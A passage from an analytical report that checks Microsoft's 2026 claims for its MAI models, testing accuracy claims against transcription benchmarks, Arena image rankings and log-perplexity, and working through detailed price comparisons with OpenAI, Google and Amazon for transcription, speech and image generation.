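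Suleyman made a bolder claim to his staff the same day, saying that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than the base model behind GPT-5.6 and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider, he said the comparison was confidential and drew on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models. Few other companies could have made this comparison, which used Microsoft's access as a partner to measure how well it could do without OpenAI.

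A public figure followed in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories all report a measure called log-perplexity. To calculate it, one shows a model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a post in which Suleyman wrote that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Microsoft's previous base model scored 0.878. OpenAI's published figures were about 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for its newest models and about 0.76 for one that had produced new results in mathematics.

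If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.819 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 44 percent on average (a geometric average, which confident mistakes lower sharply). A score of 0.76 means about 47 percent. Even a gap of three or four points can separate models of very different ability, since GPT-4 was at about 40 percent by the same calculation.

The two companies' log-perplexity figures are comparable because their models divide text into the same tokens, and Microsoft had come close to OpenAI on this measure. The figures do not support everything Suleyman told his staff. In public he said only that MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6, which is a weaker claim than beating it. OpenAI's newest models were still ahead. Log-perplexity also does not measure how well a finished model follows instructions or completes a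 long task, because much of that ability comes from post-training.

Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November at its Ignite conference. The list in gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) includes MAI-Realtime-1, which holds spoken conversations, and MAI-Decision-1.1. The table shows how the range grew after April.

| Kind of work | On sale on 2 April 2026 | Announced on 2 June 2026 | Newest by late November 2026 |
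|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | MAI-Transcribe-1 | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | MAI-Transcribe-2 |
| Text to speech | MAI-Voice-1 | MAI-Voice-2 | MAI-Voice-2.1 |
| Spoken conversation | None | None | MAI-Realtime-1 |
| Images | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.7 |
| Writing software | None | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Code-2 |
| Finding security flaws | None | None | MAI-Cyber-2-Flash |
| General reasoning | None | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Thinking-1 |

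The press was right that Microsoft was moving toward a full in-house stack. Microsoft would not have trained MAI-Base-2 if it only wanted cheap models for narrow tasks, though that explanation was reasonable in April. It now has a model for nearly every kind of work its products do, but its November list still had none for video.

But general reasoning is the only row in which Microsoft had nothing newer than its June model, and it matters most to Copilot. Microsoft's November code model, MAI-Code-2, still trails its rivals by the company's own figures. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts it at 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price, and at 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the price. Many customers would accept slightly lower quality for much less money, but Suleyman's target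 for 2027 was "the absolute frontier". Whether he meets it in text depends mostly on how well MAI-Base-2 performs after post-training and how much OpenAI and Anthropic have improved by then.

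## How good the models were: accuracy tests and rankings

Nadella's claim that MAI-Transcribe-1 was the world's most accurate transcription model across 25 languages depends on one measure, word error rate (WER), and one public test.

### Word error rate

To calculate WER, testers compare a model's transcript with one that a person has checked, called the reference. They count the words the model replaced with wrong ones (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions), and divide the total by the number of words in the reference:

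WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

Suppose someone says "the meeting starts at nine on Monday" and the model writes "the meeting started at nine Monday morning". The model has replaced "starts" with "started", dropped "on" and added "morning". That is three errors for seven spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 43 percent. Lower is better, and a model that adds enough words can score above 100 percent.

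WER counts every word error equally, so writing "fifty" for "fifteen" in a doctor's notes raises the score as much as dropping "the". Testers must also decide which differences to ignore. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, treats "twenty-five" and "25" as the same and ignores "um", for example, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. The same transcript could score differently under another tester's rules, so it is safest to compare WER figures only within one test.

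### What the FLEURS test covers

Microsoft used FLEURS, a public collection of recordings in 102 languages. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built it from 2,009 English Wikipedia sentences that human translators had already put into the other languages. They had three native speakers read each sentence aloud, and other workers then threw out recordings that did not match the text. No recording is longer than 30 seconds.

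FLEURS covers many languages but only one kind of speech: people reading an encyclopaedia aloud. They rarely hesitate, interrupt each other or switch languages halfway through, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle a sales call or an hour-long meeting.

Counting words is also difficult in some languages. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a tester has to decide where each word ends. Conneau and colleagues avoided the problem by counting wrong characters instead. Microsoft reported word error rates for all 25 languages but did not explain in its announcement how it divided Chinese into words.

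Anyone can download FLEURS, including 1,509 sentences meant for training, so a developer can legitimately tune a model to this style of speech. Microsoft has not disclosed what it trained MAI-Transcribe-1 on, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tuned the model this way.

### First on average, first in 11 languages

MAI-Transcribe-1 had an average word error rate (WER) of 3.8 percent across the 25 languages, or about one error in every 26 words, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models*. Microsoft compared it with OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and GPT-Transcribe, Scribe v2 from the voice company ElevenLabs, and one of Google's Gemini models, and it had the lowest average of the five.

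The results by language were more mixed. In a footnote to the launch announcement, Suleyman wrote that the model ranked first in 11 languages. In the other 14, it beat Whisper every time and Gemini 11 times. Including the first places, it beat Whisper in all 25 languages and Gemini in 22. VentureBeat supplied the totals for the other two rivals.

| Rival | Wins for MAI-Transcribe-1 where it ranked first | Wins in the other 14 languages | Total out of 25 |
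|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Google's Gemini | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Scribe v2 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-Transcribe | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe each matched or beat Microsoft's model in 10 of those 14 languages, so in at least six languages both did. According to a caption in The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor*, the model led in "most" of the 25 languages, but it led in only 11.

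A model can lose in most languages and still have the best average if its rivals do very badly in a few. For example, one model might have an error rate of 4 percent in each of three languages, while its rival has 3, 3 and 9 percent. The first has the better average, 4 percent to 5, despite losing in two of the three languages. Microsoft's advantage was probably of this kind, at least over Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe, which beat it in some languages. A better average is useful to a company that needs one model for customers in 25 countries, but the Danish score matters more to a court that transcribes only Danish.

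### Which Gemini model Microsoft tested

Microsoft's pages give different names for the Google model. Suleyman's footnote and the model card call it Gemini 3.1 Flash, while Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) calls it Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. VentureBeat used both names in one article.

The model called "Gemini 3.1 Flash" was almost certainly Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google's (2026) log of changes to the Gemini API records the release of Flash-Lite on 3 March. It also lists 3.1 Flash models for making images, holding live conversations and producing speech, but no general model called simply Gemini 3.1 Flash. The list of models that accompanied Google's *Release notes* (2026) in late June did not include one either, and by then Google had moved on to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash-Lite can also do the job, since it accepts audio and returns text, according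 to *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview*.

Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, it had an error rate of 3.4 percent in late November 2026, compared with 2.9 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison behind Microsoft's 22 wins out of 25 is fair for a customer choosing on price, but it does not show that Microsoft beat Google's best model.

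### The independent test

Artificial Analysis tests transcription on about eight hours of English audio from three sources. Half of the final score comes from AA-AgentTalk, a set of recordings that resemble requests to a voice assistant. The company keeps these private, so developers cannot train on them. A quarter comes from European Parliament speeches and a quarter from earnings calls, which include technical language and people talking over each other.

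On the day of the launch, Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1: Everything you need to know* (2026) ranked the model fourth, with a word error rate of 3.0 percent. Scribe v2 led with 2.3 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, each had 2.9 percent. The gap to second place is one word in a thousand, too small to matter to most customers, but Microsoft's model made about 30 percent more errors than Scribe v2.

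The test supports much of Microsoft's comparison. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported that Whisper had an error rate of 4.2 percent in the ranking that preceded the launch. In November, neither Flash-Lite nor any hosted OpenAI model had achieved an error rate as low as 3.0 percent. The exception is Scribe v2, which Microsoft's model beat on average across 25 languages of read speech but lost to on more varied English speech.

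The claim that the model was the "most accurate in the world" was still too broad. Microsoft had shown only that it had the lowest average error on FLEURS among five models, which did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro or Voxtral Small. On another page for developers, Microsoft called the model's accuracy only "competitive", which fits the independent result better.

Microsoft also claimed that the model coped well with background noise, poor recordings and overlapping speech. It offered three sample clips as evidence, from a café, an office and a concert, but no error rates. In the office clip, where the speakers mix Spanish and English, the model apparently transcribed its own name as "my transcribe one". Names are hard for any transcription model because they often cannot be spelled from sound alone.

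### Later transcription models

Microsoft replaced the model twice in five months. The table keeps its own tests apart from the independent ones.

| Model | Release | Microsoft's FLEURS average | Artificial Analysis, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April 2026 | 3.8% over 25 languages | 3.0%, fourth |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2 June 2026 | 4.86% over 43 languages | 2.4%, third |
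| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 3 September 2026 | 5.2% over 60 languages | 2.0%, second |

The FLEURS averages rise because Microsoft kept adding languages, many of which have fewer recordings to train on. For the 25 most-used languages, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* reports an average error rate of 3.4 percent, about a tenth lower than the April model's.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) gives the June model an error rate of 4.86 percent, compared with 5.53 percent for Scribe v2, 5.63 percent for Google's Flash-Lite and 5.73 percent for OpenAI's model. The independent ranking was again less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) placed the model behind Scribe v2 and a preview model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft's model came second on the parliamentary speeches, with an error rate of 1.6 percent, fourth on the investor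 calls (4.0 percent) and fifth on the private recordings (2.0 percent). Weighted as described above, these rates average 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.4 percent.

Artificial Analysis relaxed its rules for matching words in April and May, so the April score is not strictly comparable with the later ones. But the scores of Scribe v2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small fell by only about 0.1 points each between April and November, so the new rules probably explain little of Microsoft's improvement from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. The improvement may still be smaller than these scores suggest, because Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) appears to put the older model at 2.6 percent.

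The June model also lets customers supply a list of names and technical terms to listen for. In Microsoft's example, the model without a list turned the Irish name Aoife into "Oif" and the Mexican name Xochitl into "Societal". With the list, it spelled both correctly. Microsoft reported that such lists cut errors on FLEURS by up to 30 percent, but to benefit, customers must know in advance which names will come up.

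Microsoft returned to its broadest claim with the September model. The full title of Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) adds "in the world", but the text reports second place on Artificial Analysis. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* attributed the FLEURS result to Microsoft and noted that Alibaba's model was still ahead on Artificial Analysis, the independent test. By late November, ElevenLabs had also passed Microsoft on that leaderboard with Scribe v3, which had an error rate of 1.9 percent, and a model from China Telecom had tied Microsoft's at 2.0 percent. Microsoft had still improved faster than most of its rivals, and its model by then made fewer errors than any from Google or OpenAI.

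### What third place on Arena meant

A request has no single correct picture to compare results with, so rankings of image generators usually rely on people's preferences. WaveSpeedAI's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* explains that a user on Arena.ai types a request, gets a picture from each of two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Because the models are unnamed, a famous company name gives no advantage.

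Arena turns the votes into ratings with a method related to the Elo system in chess. A model gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will win. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When two models have equal ratings, each wins half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. Even leading models lose often. *Image Generators in the Arena* described a similar ranking by Artificial Analysis in which the top model at the time, Midjourney v6, had won 71 percent of its contests.

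These votes show which pictures people like for the requests they happen to type. Most voters may hardly notice a misspelled product label, but an advertising agency might need the spelling to be right every time.

Microsoft's claim for MAI-Image-2 was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Microsoft AI announced it in March as the "#3 model family", and Suleyman also used the word "family" in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI*. A family is a group of related models from one developer, and the ranking counts each family once, by its best model. If Google's models held the first two places, OpenAI's the next two, and Microsoft's the fifth, Microsoft would have the third-best family but only the fifth-best model.

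The Next Web left out the word "family", and Microsoft did too when it wrote "Debuted at #3" on a page for developers. Ranking by family is a reasonable way to compare companies because it stops one company from filling the top of the list with near-copies of the same model. However, more than two individual models could be better than the model in third place.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) put the next model third on 26 May, this time without the qualification about families, and called it a "step change" from MAI-Image-2. The newer model also came second in Arena's separate ranking for image editing, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*.

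In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the model ranked second, with a rating 79 points above its predecessor's. By the formula above, people should prefer the newer model's picture about 61 percent of the time. The gain was larger, at 91 points, for pictures containing text.

Voters on Arena and Artificial Analysis broadly agreed about MAI-Image-2.6. On 4 September it ranked second on Arena for both making and editing pictures, and on Artificial Analysis it ranked second for making them and first for editing, according to Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026). Microsoft chose when to report these rankings, but outsiders cast the votes, so they are better evidence than a company's own test. WPP's creative chief, Rob Reilly, called MAI-Image-2 a "genuine game-changer" in Microsoft's April announcement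 and endorsed a successor in July, but his praise is weaker evidence than the rankings because WPP is a Microsoft customer and Microsoft selected the quotations.

### The voice model

Microsoft offered the least evidence for MAI-Voice-1. Suleyman called it "top-tier" and described its speech as natural, expressive and able to keep the same voice over long passages. The announcement gave no score or ranking, and its only performance figure was for speed. Microsoft invited people to listen for themselves in two Copilot features.

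Speech quality is harder to score than transcription because a sentence can be read well in many ways. Testers can play listeners two unnamed voices and ask which sounds more natural, much as Arena does with images. They can also run the synthetic speech through a transcription model and count the errors, which measures how clear the words are but not how pleasant the speech is to listen to. Microsoft's description of its speech model as "top-tier" was only its own opinion without results from either kind of test.

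## Speech prices set against OpenAI and Google

Microsoft and its rivals publish most of their prices, so they are easier to check than the quality of a synthetic voice. Microsoft's claim about price is harder to work out, because on launch day it described the models as cheap in three ways, and each implies a different comparison.

- A heading in Suleyman's launch announcement called them "better, faster, and cheaper than our competitors". Competitors include every company that sells similar models, such as OpenAI and ElevenLabs.
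- Suleyman told VentureBeat that they would be the cheapest from any hyperscaler, and named Amazon and Google.
- The announcement also said that MAI-Transcribe-1 had "the best price-performance of any large cloud provider". A rival could charge less without disproving this, if its transcripts were slower to arrive or had more mistakes.

OpenAI develops models and rents computing power from cloud companies, including Microsoft, so it is not a hyperscaler. Microsoft could therefore be the cheapest hyperscaler even if OpenAI charged half as much for the same work.

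### Transcription prices in April 2026

Microsoft prices transcription by the hour, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon price it by the minute. Microsoft's $0.36 an hour equals $0.006 a minute. The table shows list prices before any monthly volume discounts.

| Service | Price per minute | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.006 | $0.36 |
| Microsoft's older "fast" transcription | $0.006 | $0.36 |
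| Microsoft's older batch transcription | $0.003 | $0.18 |
| OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe | $0.006 | $0.36 |
| OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | $0.003 | $0.18 |
| Google, standard | $0.016 | $0.96 |
| Google, dynamic batch | $0.003 | $0.18 |
| Amazon Transcribe | $0.024 | $1.44 |

Some of these prices changed later in 2026, so a current price list is poor evidence of April's prices. The price tracker *सार्वजनिक LLM API मूल्य* ("Public LLM API prices") listed OpenAI's larger model at $0.006 a minute on 30 March, three days before the launch. Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents* put the smaller model at about $0.003 a minute when it came out in 2025, and OpenAI still listed it at that price in August 2026.

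In August 2023, Google announced a cut in its standard rate from $0.024 to $0.016 (Barnes and Ioannou, 2023, *Cloud Speech-to-Text V2 API and Chirp are now Generally Available*). Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* listed the same rate three years later. *AWS Transcribe*, a developer's blog post dated 15 April 2026, gives both Google rates in the table, along with Amazon's $0.024.

Sources disagree on the price of batch transcription, one of Microsoft's older services. Jha (2025), in an answer on Microsoft's support forum, puts both fast and batch transcription at $0.36 an hour, while the April blog post puts batch at $0.18. The lower figure is probably right, because Microsoft's price list has separate entries for the two services and a footnote about new batch pricing.

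MAI-Transcribe-1 cost the same as OpenAI's main transcription model and twice as much as OpenAI's smaller one. Deepgram, a speech recognition specialist, also charged less than Microsoft, at $0.0043 a minute for prerecorded audio. Whisper, which Microsoft included in its own accuracy comparison, is free to download, but users have to supply the computing power.

Microsoft's existing customers did not get a price cut either. Microsoft AI wrote at the launch that it was "passing efficiency gains directly to customers", but fast transcription had already cost $0.36 an hour the previous November, so customers who switched got a faster model for the same price.

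### A month with 10,000 hours of audio

Google and Amazon charge less per minute as a customer's monthly volume grows, so comparing starting prices overstates what large customers pay them. For example, a broadcaster transcribing 10,000 hours of old programmes in one month would use 600,000 minutes.

| Service | Calculation at April 2026 prices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 10,000 × $0.36 | $3,600 |
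| gpt-4o-transcribe | 600,000 × $0.006 | $3,600 |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | 600,000 × $0.003 | $1,800 |
| Google, standard | 500,000 × $0.016 + 100,000 × $0.010 | $9,000 |
| Google, dynamic batch | 600,000 × $0.003 | $1,800 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 250,000 × $0.024 + 350,000 × $0.015 | $11,250 |

For this job, Microsoft charged 40 percent of Google's standard price and 32 percent of Amazon's, but twice Google's dynamic batch price. Suleyman was therefore right about Amazon in April, but right about Google only if the comparison excludes dynamic batch.

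At very large volumes, even Google's standard service became cheaper. Google charges $0.008 a minute for the second million minutes in a month and $0.004 for everything after that. The first two million minutes cost $21,000 in total, so for a customer with x minutes the two bills are equal when

21,000 + 0.004 × (x − 2,000,000) = 0.006x.

The solution is 6.5 million minutes, or about 108,000 hours, a month. Few customers have that much audio, and those that do rarely pay list prices. Google and Amazon invite large customers to negotiate, and Microsoft says its prices depend on the customer's agreement. Amazon's lowest published rate in April was $0.0102, so its list price was higher than Microsoft's at any volume.

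### Waiting time and missing features

Google can sell dynamic batch cheaply because it runs the jobs on computers that would otherwise be idle. In exchange, customers may have to wait up to 24 hours for a transcript, as Barnes and Ioannou explained. The broadcaster with an archive would hardly notice the delay and could save $1,800 by choosing Google. Reporters who need an interview transcribed before a deadline could not use the service, and for them MAI-Transcribe-1 was much cheaper than anything in Google's or Amazon's dedicated transcription services.

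Google's standard rate also covers live speech, which MAI-Transcribe-1 could not yet transcribe. Microsoft customers who wanted live captions needed the company's older real-time service, which cost about $1.00 an hour ($0.0167 a minute), slightly more than Google's $0.96.

The April model also lacked speaker labels, which Amazon includes in its standard price and Microsoft's own fast transcription included at no extra charge. In the 10,000-hour example, Amazon cost $7,650 more than MAI-Transcribe-1, or about 77 cents more per hour of audio. A customer who needed speaker labels would have saved money with MAI-Transcribe-1 only if adding them another way cost less than that.

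Call centres often record the agent and the caller on separate channels, which makes it easy to tell them apart. For these recordings, the billing rules matter as much as the rates. Google bills each channel separately, so 10,000 hours of two-channel calls count as 20,000 hours and cost $3,600 in dynamic batch. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts two channels as one, according to *Amazon Transcribe Pricing*. A Microsoft customer could have made up for the missing speaker labels by uploading each channel as its own file, but would also have paid for 20,000 hours, or $7,200.

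Amazon charges for at least 15 seconds per request to its speech service, so an app that sends three-second voice commands pays five times the advertised rate. Microsoft and Google bill by the second.

These differences also make "price-performance" hard to judge, and Microsoft gave no formula for it. Presumably the company meant that customers get more accuracy and speed for their money than they would from Google or Amazon, which may well be true. But Microsoft published only a price comparison with its two main cloud rivals' transcription services, without accuracy results for those services. Its accuracy comparison included no Amazon model, and the Google model in it came from the Gemini family, whereas the standard and dynamic batch prices above are for older models such as Chirp.

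### The cost of an hour of synthetic speech

MAI-Voice-1 cost $22 per million characters. To turn this into a price per hour, one has to assume how fast the voice speaks. At 150 words a minute, a common pace for narration, and six characters per word including the space, an hour of English takes

150 × 6 × 60 = 54,000 characters,

which cost about $1.19, or 2 cents a minute. A slow reader at 130 words a minute would bring the price down to $1.03 an hour, and a fast one at 180 would raise it to $1.43. Microsoft charges the same for the text in each case. The fast reader simply gets through more of it in an hour.

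OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts cost about 1.5 cents a minute, or $0.90 an hour, when it came out in 2025, according to Neowin. If that was still the price in April 2026, MAI-Voice-1 was about a third more expensive. A 500,000-character novel, which lasts a little over nine hours at the assumed pace, would have cost $11 with Microsoft's model and about $8.30 with OpenAI's. OpenAI charges mainly for the length of the audio, so a slower voice raises its price relative to Microsoft's. The two models cost the same at about 114 words a minute, which is slower than most people would want.

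The April price is less certain here than for transcription because OpenAI's August list of audio models did not include gpt-4o-mini-tts. MAI-Voice-1 could also imitate a particular person's voice, while OpenAI was still exploring custom voices when it launched its model. OpenAI's lower price would not have helped a publisher that wanted audiobooks in its authors' voices without recording them reading the books.

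Microsoft offered these copied voices through a feature called Personal Voice. On its December price list, creating a voice is free, but Microsoft charges for the speech and a monthly fee for storage. The storage fee is per thousand voices, so it matters mainly to apps that store one for each user.

Suleyman's claim about the hyperscalers covered all three models, so for voices it means that Amazon and Google had nothing comparable for less than $22 per million characters. He named no rival voice or price, and the launch announcement said only that MAI-Voice-1 delivered its quality and speed "affordably". The claim is unproven for speech synthesis, and it would be hard to test fairly without deciding which voices are comparable.

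Microsoft's *Azure AI Speech pricing* lists ordinary neural voices, higher-quality "Neural HD" voices and MAI-Voice separately. In the launch announcement, Microsoft called the new models cheaper than those of competitors, but it did not compare the price of MAI-Voice-1 with those of the older Azure voices. Microsoft also sells its ordinary neural voices in monthly packages of 80 million to 2 billion characters. The smallest package covers about 1,500 hours of speech, so a company that reads out many routine announcements would also need to consider the package prices.

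### Transcription prices from June to December

Microsoft kept the price at $0.36 an hour when it replaced the April model with MAI-Transcribe-1.5 on 2 June. Microsoft AI called the new model the "most cost‑effective transcription model of any hyper-scaler". Google's dynamic batch still cost half as much, and Amazon soon invalidated the rest of Microsoft's argument.

Amazon was still charging $0.024 a minute on 5 June, according to *All AWS Transcribe Plans & Pricing* by the price tracker CostBench. By August, Amazon had cut the rate to $0.006 for finished recordings and charged $0.01 for live speech. It also no longer reserved its best rates for large customers. In its own example, two million minutes of recordings cost $12,000, or $0.006 a minute.

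Amazon's new price matched Microsoft's. It is unclear whether Microsoft's launch influenced the cut, since OpenAI had charged the same amount for longer. The cut lowered the broadcaster's bill at Amazon from $11,250 to $3,600, and Amazon included speaker labels, which MAI-Transcribe-1.5 still lacked. Within about four months, Suleyman's April claim about Amazon was no longer true for transcription.

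OpenAI then went lower than both. LLM Gateway's *GPT Transcribe* dates the release of its gpt-transcribe model to 28 July, and OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* gives the price as $0.0045 a minute, or $0.27 an hour. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* noted that this was 25 percent below the price of gpt-4o-transcribe. (The date also clears up a confusing name in Microsoft's April accuracy results. The "GPT-Transcribe" in them must have been gpt-4o-transcribe, because the model OpenAI now sells as gpt-transcribe was not yet out.)

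Google followed on 26 August with a new model, announced in *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*. According to Build Fast with AI's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Review* (2026), Google charges about $0.003 a minute for the audio plus $12 per million tokens for the transcript. For ordinary speech, the total is around $0.005 a minute, or $0.30 an hour. A recording with long silences costs less because the transcript is shorter.

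Microsoft AI responded a week later, on 3 September, by launching MAI-Transcribe-2 at $0.10 an hour, which it called "the best price on the market". eWeek calculated that this was 72 percent below Microsoft's previous price. The new model could also label speakers. The next table repeats the 10,000-hour example with the later prices.

| Service | Price per hour | 10,000 hours in a month | Date of latest price |
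|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 | $1,000 | December |
| Google, dynamic batch | $0.18 | $1,800 | November |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | $0.18 | $1,800 | August |
| ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 | about $0.22 | about $2,200 | September |
| gpt-transcribe | $0.27 | $2,700 | September |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | about $0.30 | about $3,000 | September |
| Amazon Transcribe | $0.36 | $3,600 | November |
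| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | $0.36 | $3,600 | September |
| Google, standard | $0.96, less at high volume | $9,000 | November |

The November figures come from Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text 价格*, the Chinese version of its price list, and from CostBench's *AWS Transcribe Pricing Calculator 2026*, which puts 1,000 hours of recordings at $360.

MAI-Transcribe-2 was the first Microsoft transcription model to be clearly cheaper than its competitors, including OpenAI's. It cost less than even Google's dynamic batch rate with the largest published discount, which requires a three-year commitment and lowers the rate to $0.0024 a minute, or just over 14 cents an hour. Microsoft's customers also do not have to wait a day for transcripts, as they might with Google's batch service.

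Microsoft's price advantage was smaller for live speech. Microsoft AI priced the streaming version of MAI-Transcribe-2 at $0.54 an hour, also for a limited time. Google's live Gemini model costs about the same, at roughly $0.009 a minute, and Amazon charges $0.60 an hour. OpenAI charged the most, at $0.017 a minute or $1.02 an hour on its November price list. Microsoft's streaming version cannot label speakers, so a company captioning a panel discussion might still prefer Amazon's service at six cents more an hour.

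Microsoft retired MAI-Transcribe-1, the April transcription model, on 15 September, less than six months after releasing it. By 4 December the Azure price list included only its two successors.

The ten-cent price is a promotion that ends on 31 December, according to the Azure price list and Microsoft's product page as of 3 December. Microsoft had not disclosed the price that would follow when eWeek examined the offer in September, and the December product page still gave none. If Microsoft went back to $0.36, the broadcaster's monthly bill would rise from $1,000 to its April level of $3,600. At any price above $0.18 an hour, Google's dynamic batch would again be cheaper for customers who can wait, and above $0.27, OpenAI's gpt-transcribe would again be cheaper for those who cannot.

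The model was also still in public preview in September, with no guaranteed level of service. For both reasons, eWeek advised businesses to try it on a limited scale and not move their most important work to it yet.

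## Image prices set against OpenAI and Google

In the launch announcement, Suleyman described MAI-Image-2 as having a "competitive price-to-performance", a weaker claim than the heading's "cheaper than our competitors". Checking his claim requires the price per image, which Microsoft did not publish because it bills for images by the token.

### From tokens to pictures

Nearly all of the bill is for the image itself, since a 300-character prompt is about 75 text tokens, which cost less than 0.05 cents.

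The number of image tokens depends on the picture's size and, with some models, on a quality setting. OpenAI says its models up to GPT Image 1.5 make a picture by first producing image tokens, so a picture with more tokens costs more and takes longer. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture uses 272 tokens at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. The high-quality picture therefore costs about 15 times as much as the low-quality one, at the same price per token.

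Microsoft launched MAI-Image-2 at $33 per million image tokens, about 3 percent more than GPT Image 1.5, which then cost $32 according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5*. Both companies charged $5 per million text tokens. Token prices are a poor guide to the price of a picture because each company decides how many tokens a picture counts as. Google charged $30 per million image tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but a square picture from that model uses 1,290 tokens and costs 3.9 cents, compared with 3.4 cents for one from GPT Image 1.5 at medium quality.

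### The missing token count

Microsoft does not publish the number of tokens in a MAI-Image-2 picture. The Microsoft documentation gives the permitted sizes and the maximum length of a request, and Azure's price page lists the model only by the million tokens. The exact cost can therefore only be given as a formula:

cost in dollars = (5 × text tokens + 33 × image tokens) / 1,000,000.

One of the two estimates of the missing token count comes from Ganguly's *Generate Images with MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2e*, a set of worked examples for Foundry developers. It uses 1,056 tokens for a square picture but calls the figure approximate. OpenAI's count for medium quality is also 1,056, so Ganguly may have borrowed it.

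The other estimate is 1,024 tokens per image. The *MAI-Image-2e Cost Calculator* from Maxim, which sells software for managing AI models, prices one image from a cheaper variant of MAI-Image-2 at two cents. At that variant's rate of $19.50 per million tokens, two cents buys about 1,024 tokens. Maxim's *mai-image-2.5 Cost Calculator* also gives 1,024 tokens as the maximum output of MAI-Image-2's June successor, which has the same image size limit. That would mean one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square.

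The prices also suggest that each MAI-Image-2 picture counts as 1,024 tokens. At that count, a million pictures cost 1,024 × $33 = $33,792. A million medium-quality pictures from GPT Image 1.5 cost the same, 1,056 × $32 = $33,792. The match could be a coincidence, but Microsoft may well have chosen $33 to match OpenAI's price for a medium-quality picture. If so, Microsoft charged more per token only because it counted fewer tokens in each picture.

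### The cost of one picture and of 10,000

The table compares what an online shop would pay for 10,000 square illustrations for its product pages. It assumes MAI-Image-2 uses 1,024 tokens per image and excludes the cost of text prompts, which would add about $4 to the total at Microsoft's and OpenAI's rates. The Google prices are from May 2026.

| Model | Price per million image tokens | Tokens per picture | One picture | 10,000 pictures |
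|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | $33 | about 1,024 | 3.4 cents | $338 |
| GPT Image 1.5, low quality | $32 | 272 | 0.9 cents | $87 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | $32 | 1,056 | 3.4 cents | $338 |
| GPT Image 1.5, high quality | $32 | 4,160 | 13.3 cents | $1,331 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | $30 | 1,290 | 3.9 cents | $387 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | $60 | 1,120 | 6.7 cents | $672 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | $120 | 1,120 | 13.4 cents | $1,344 |
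| Google's Imagen 4 Fast | Billed by the picture | Not applicable | 2.0 cents | $200 |

With Ganguly's estimate of 1,056 tokens, the shop would pay Microsoft $348, which hardly changes the comparison.

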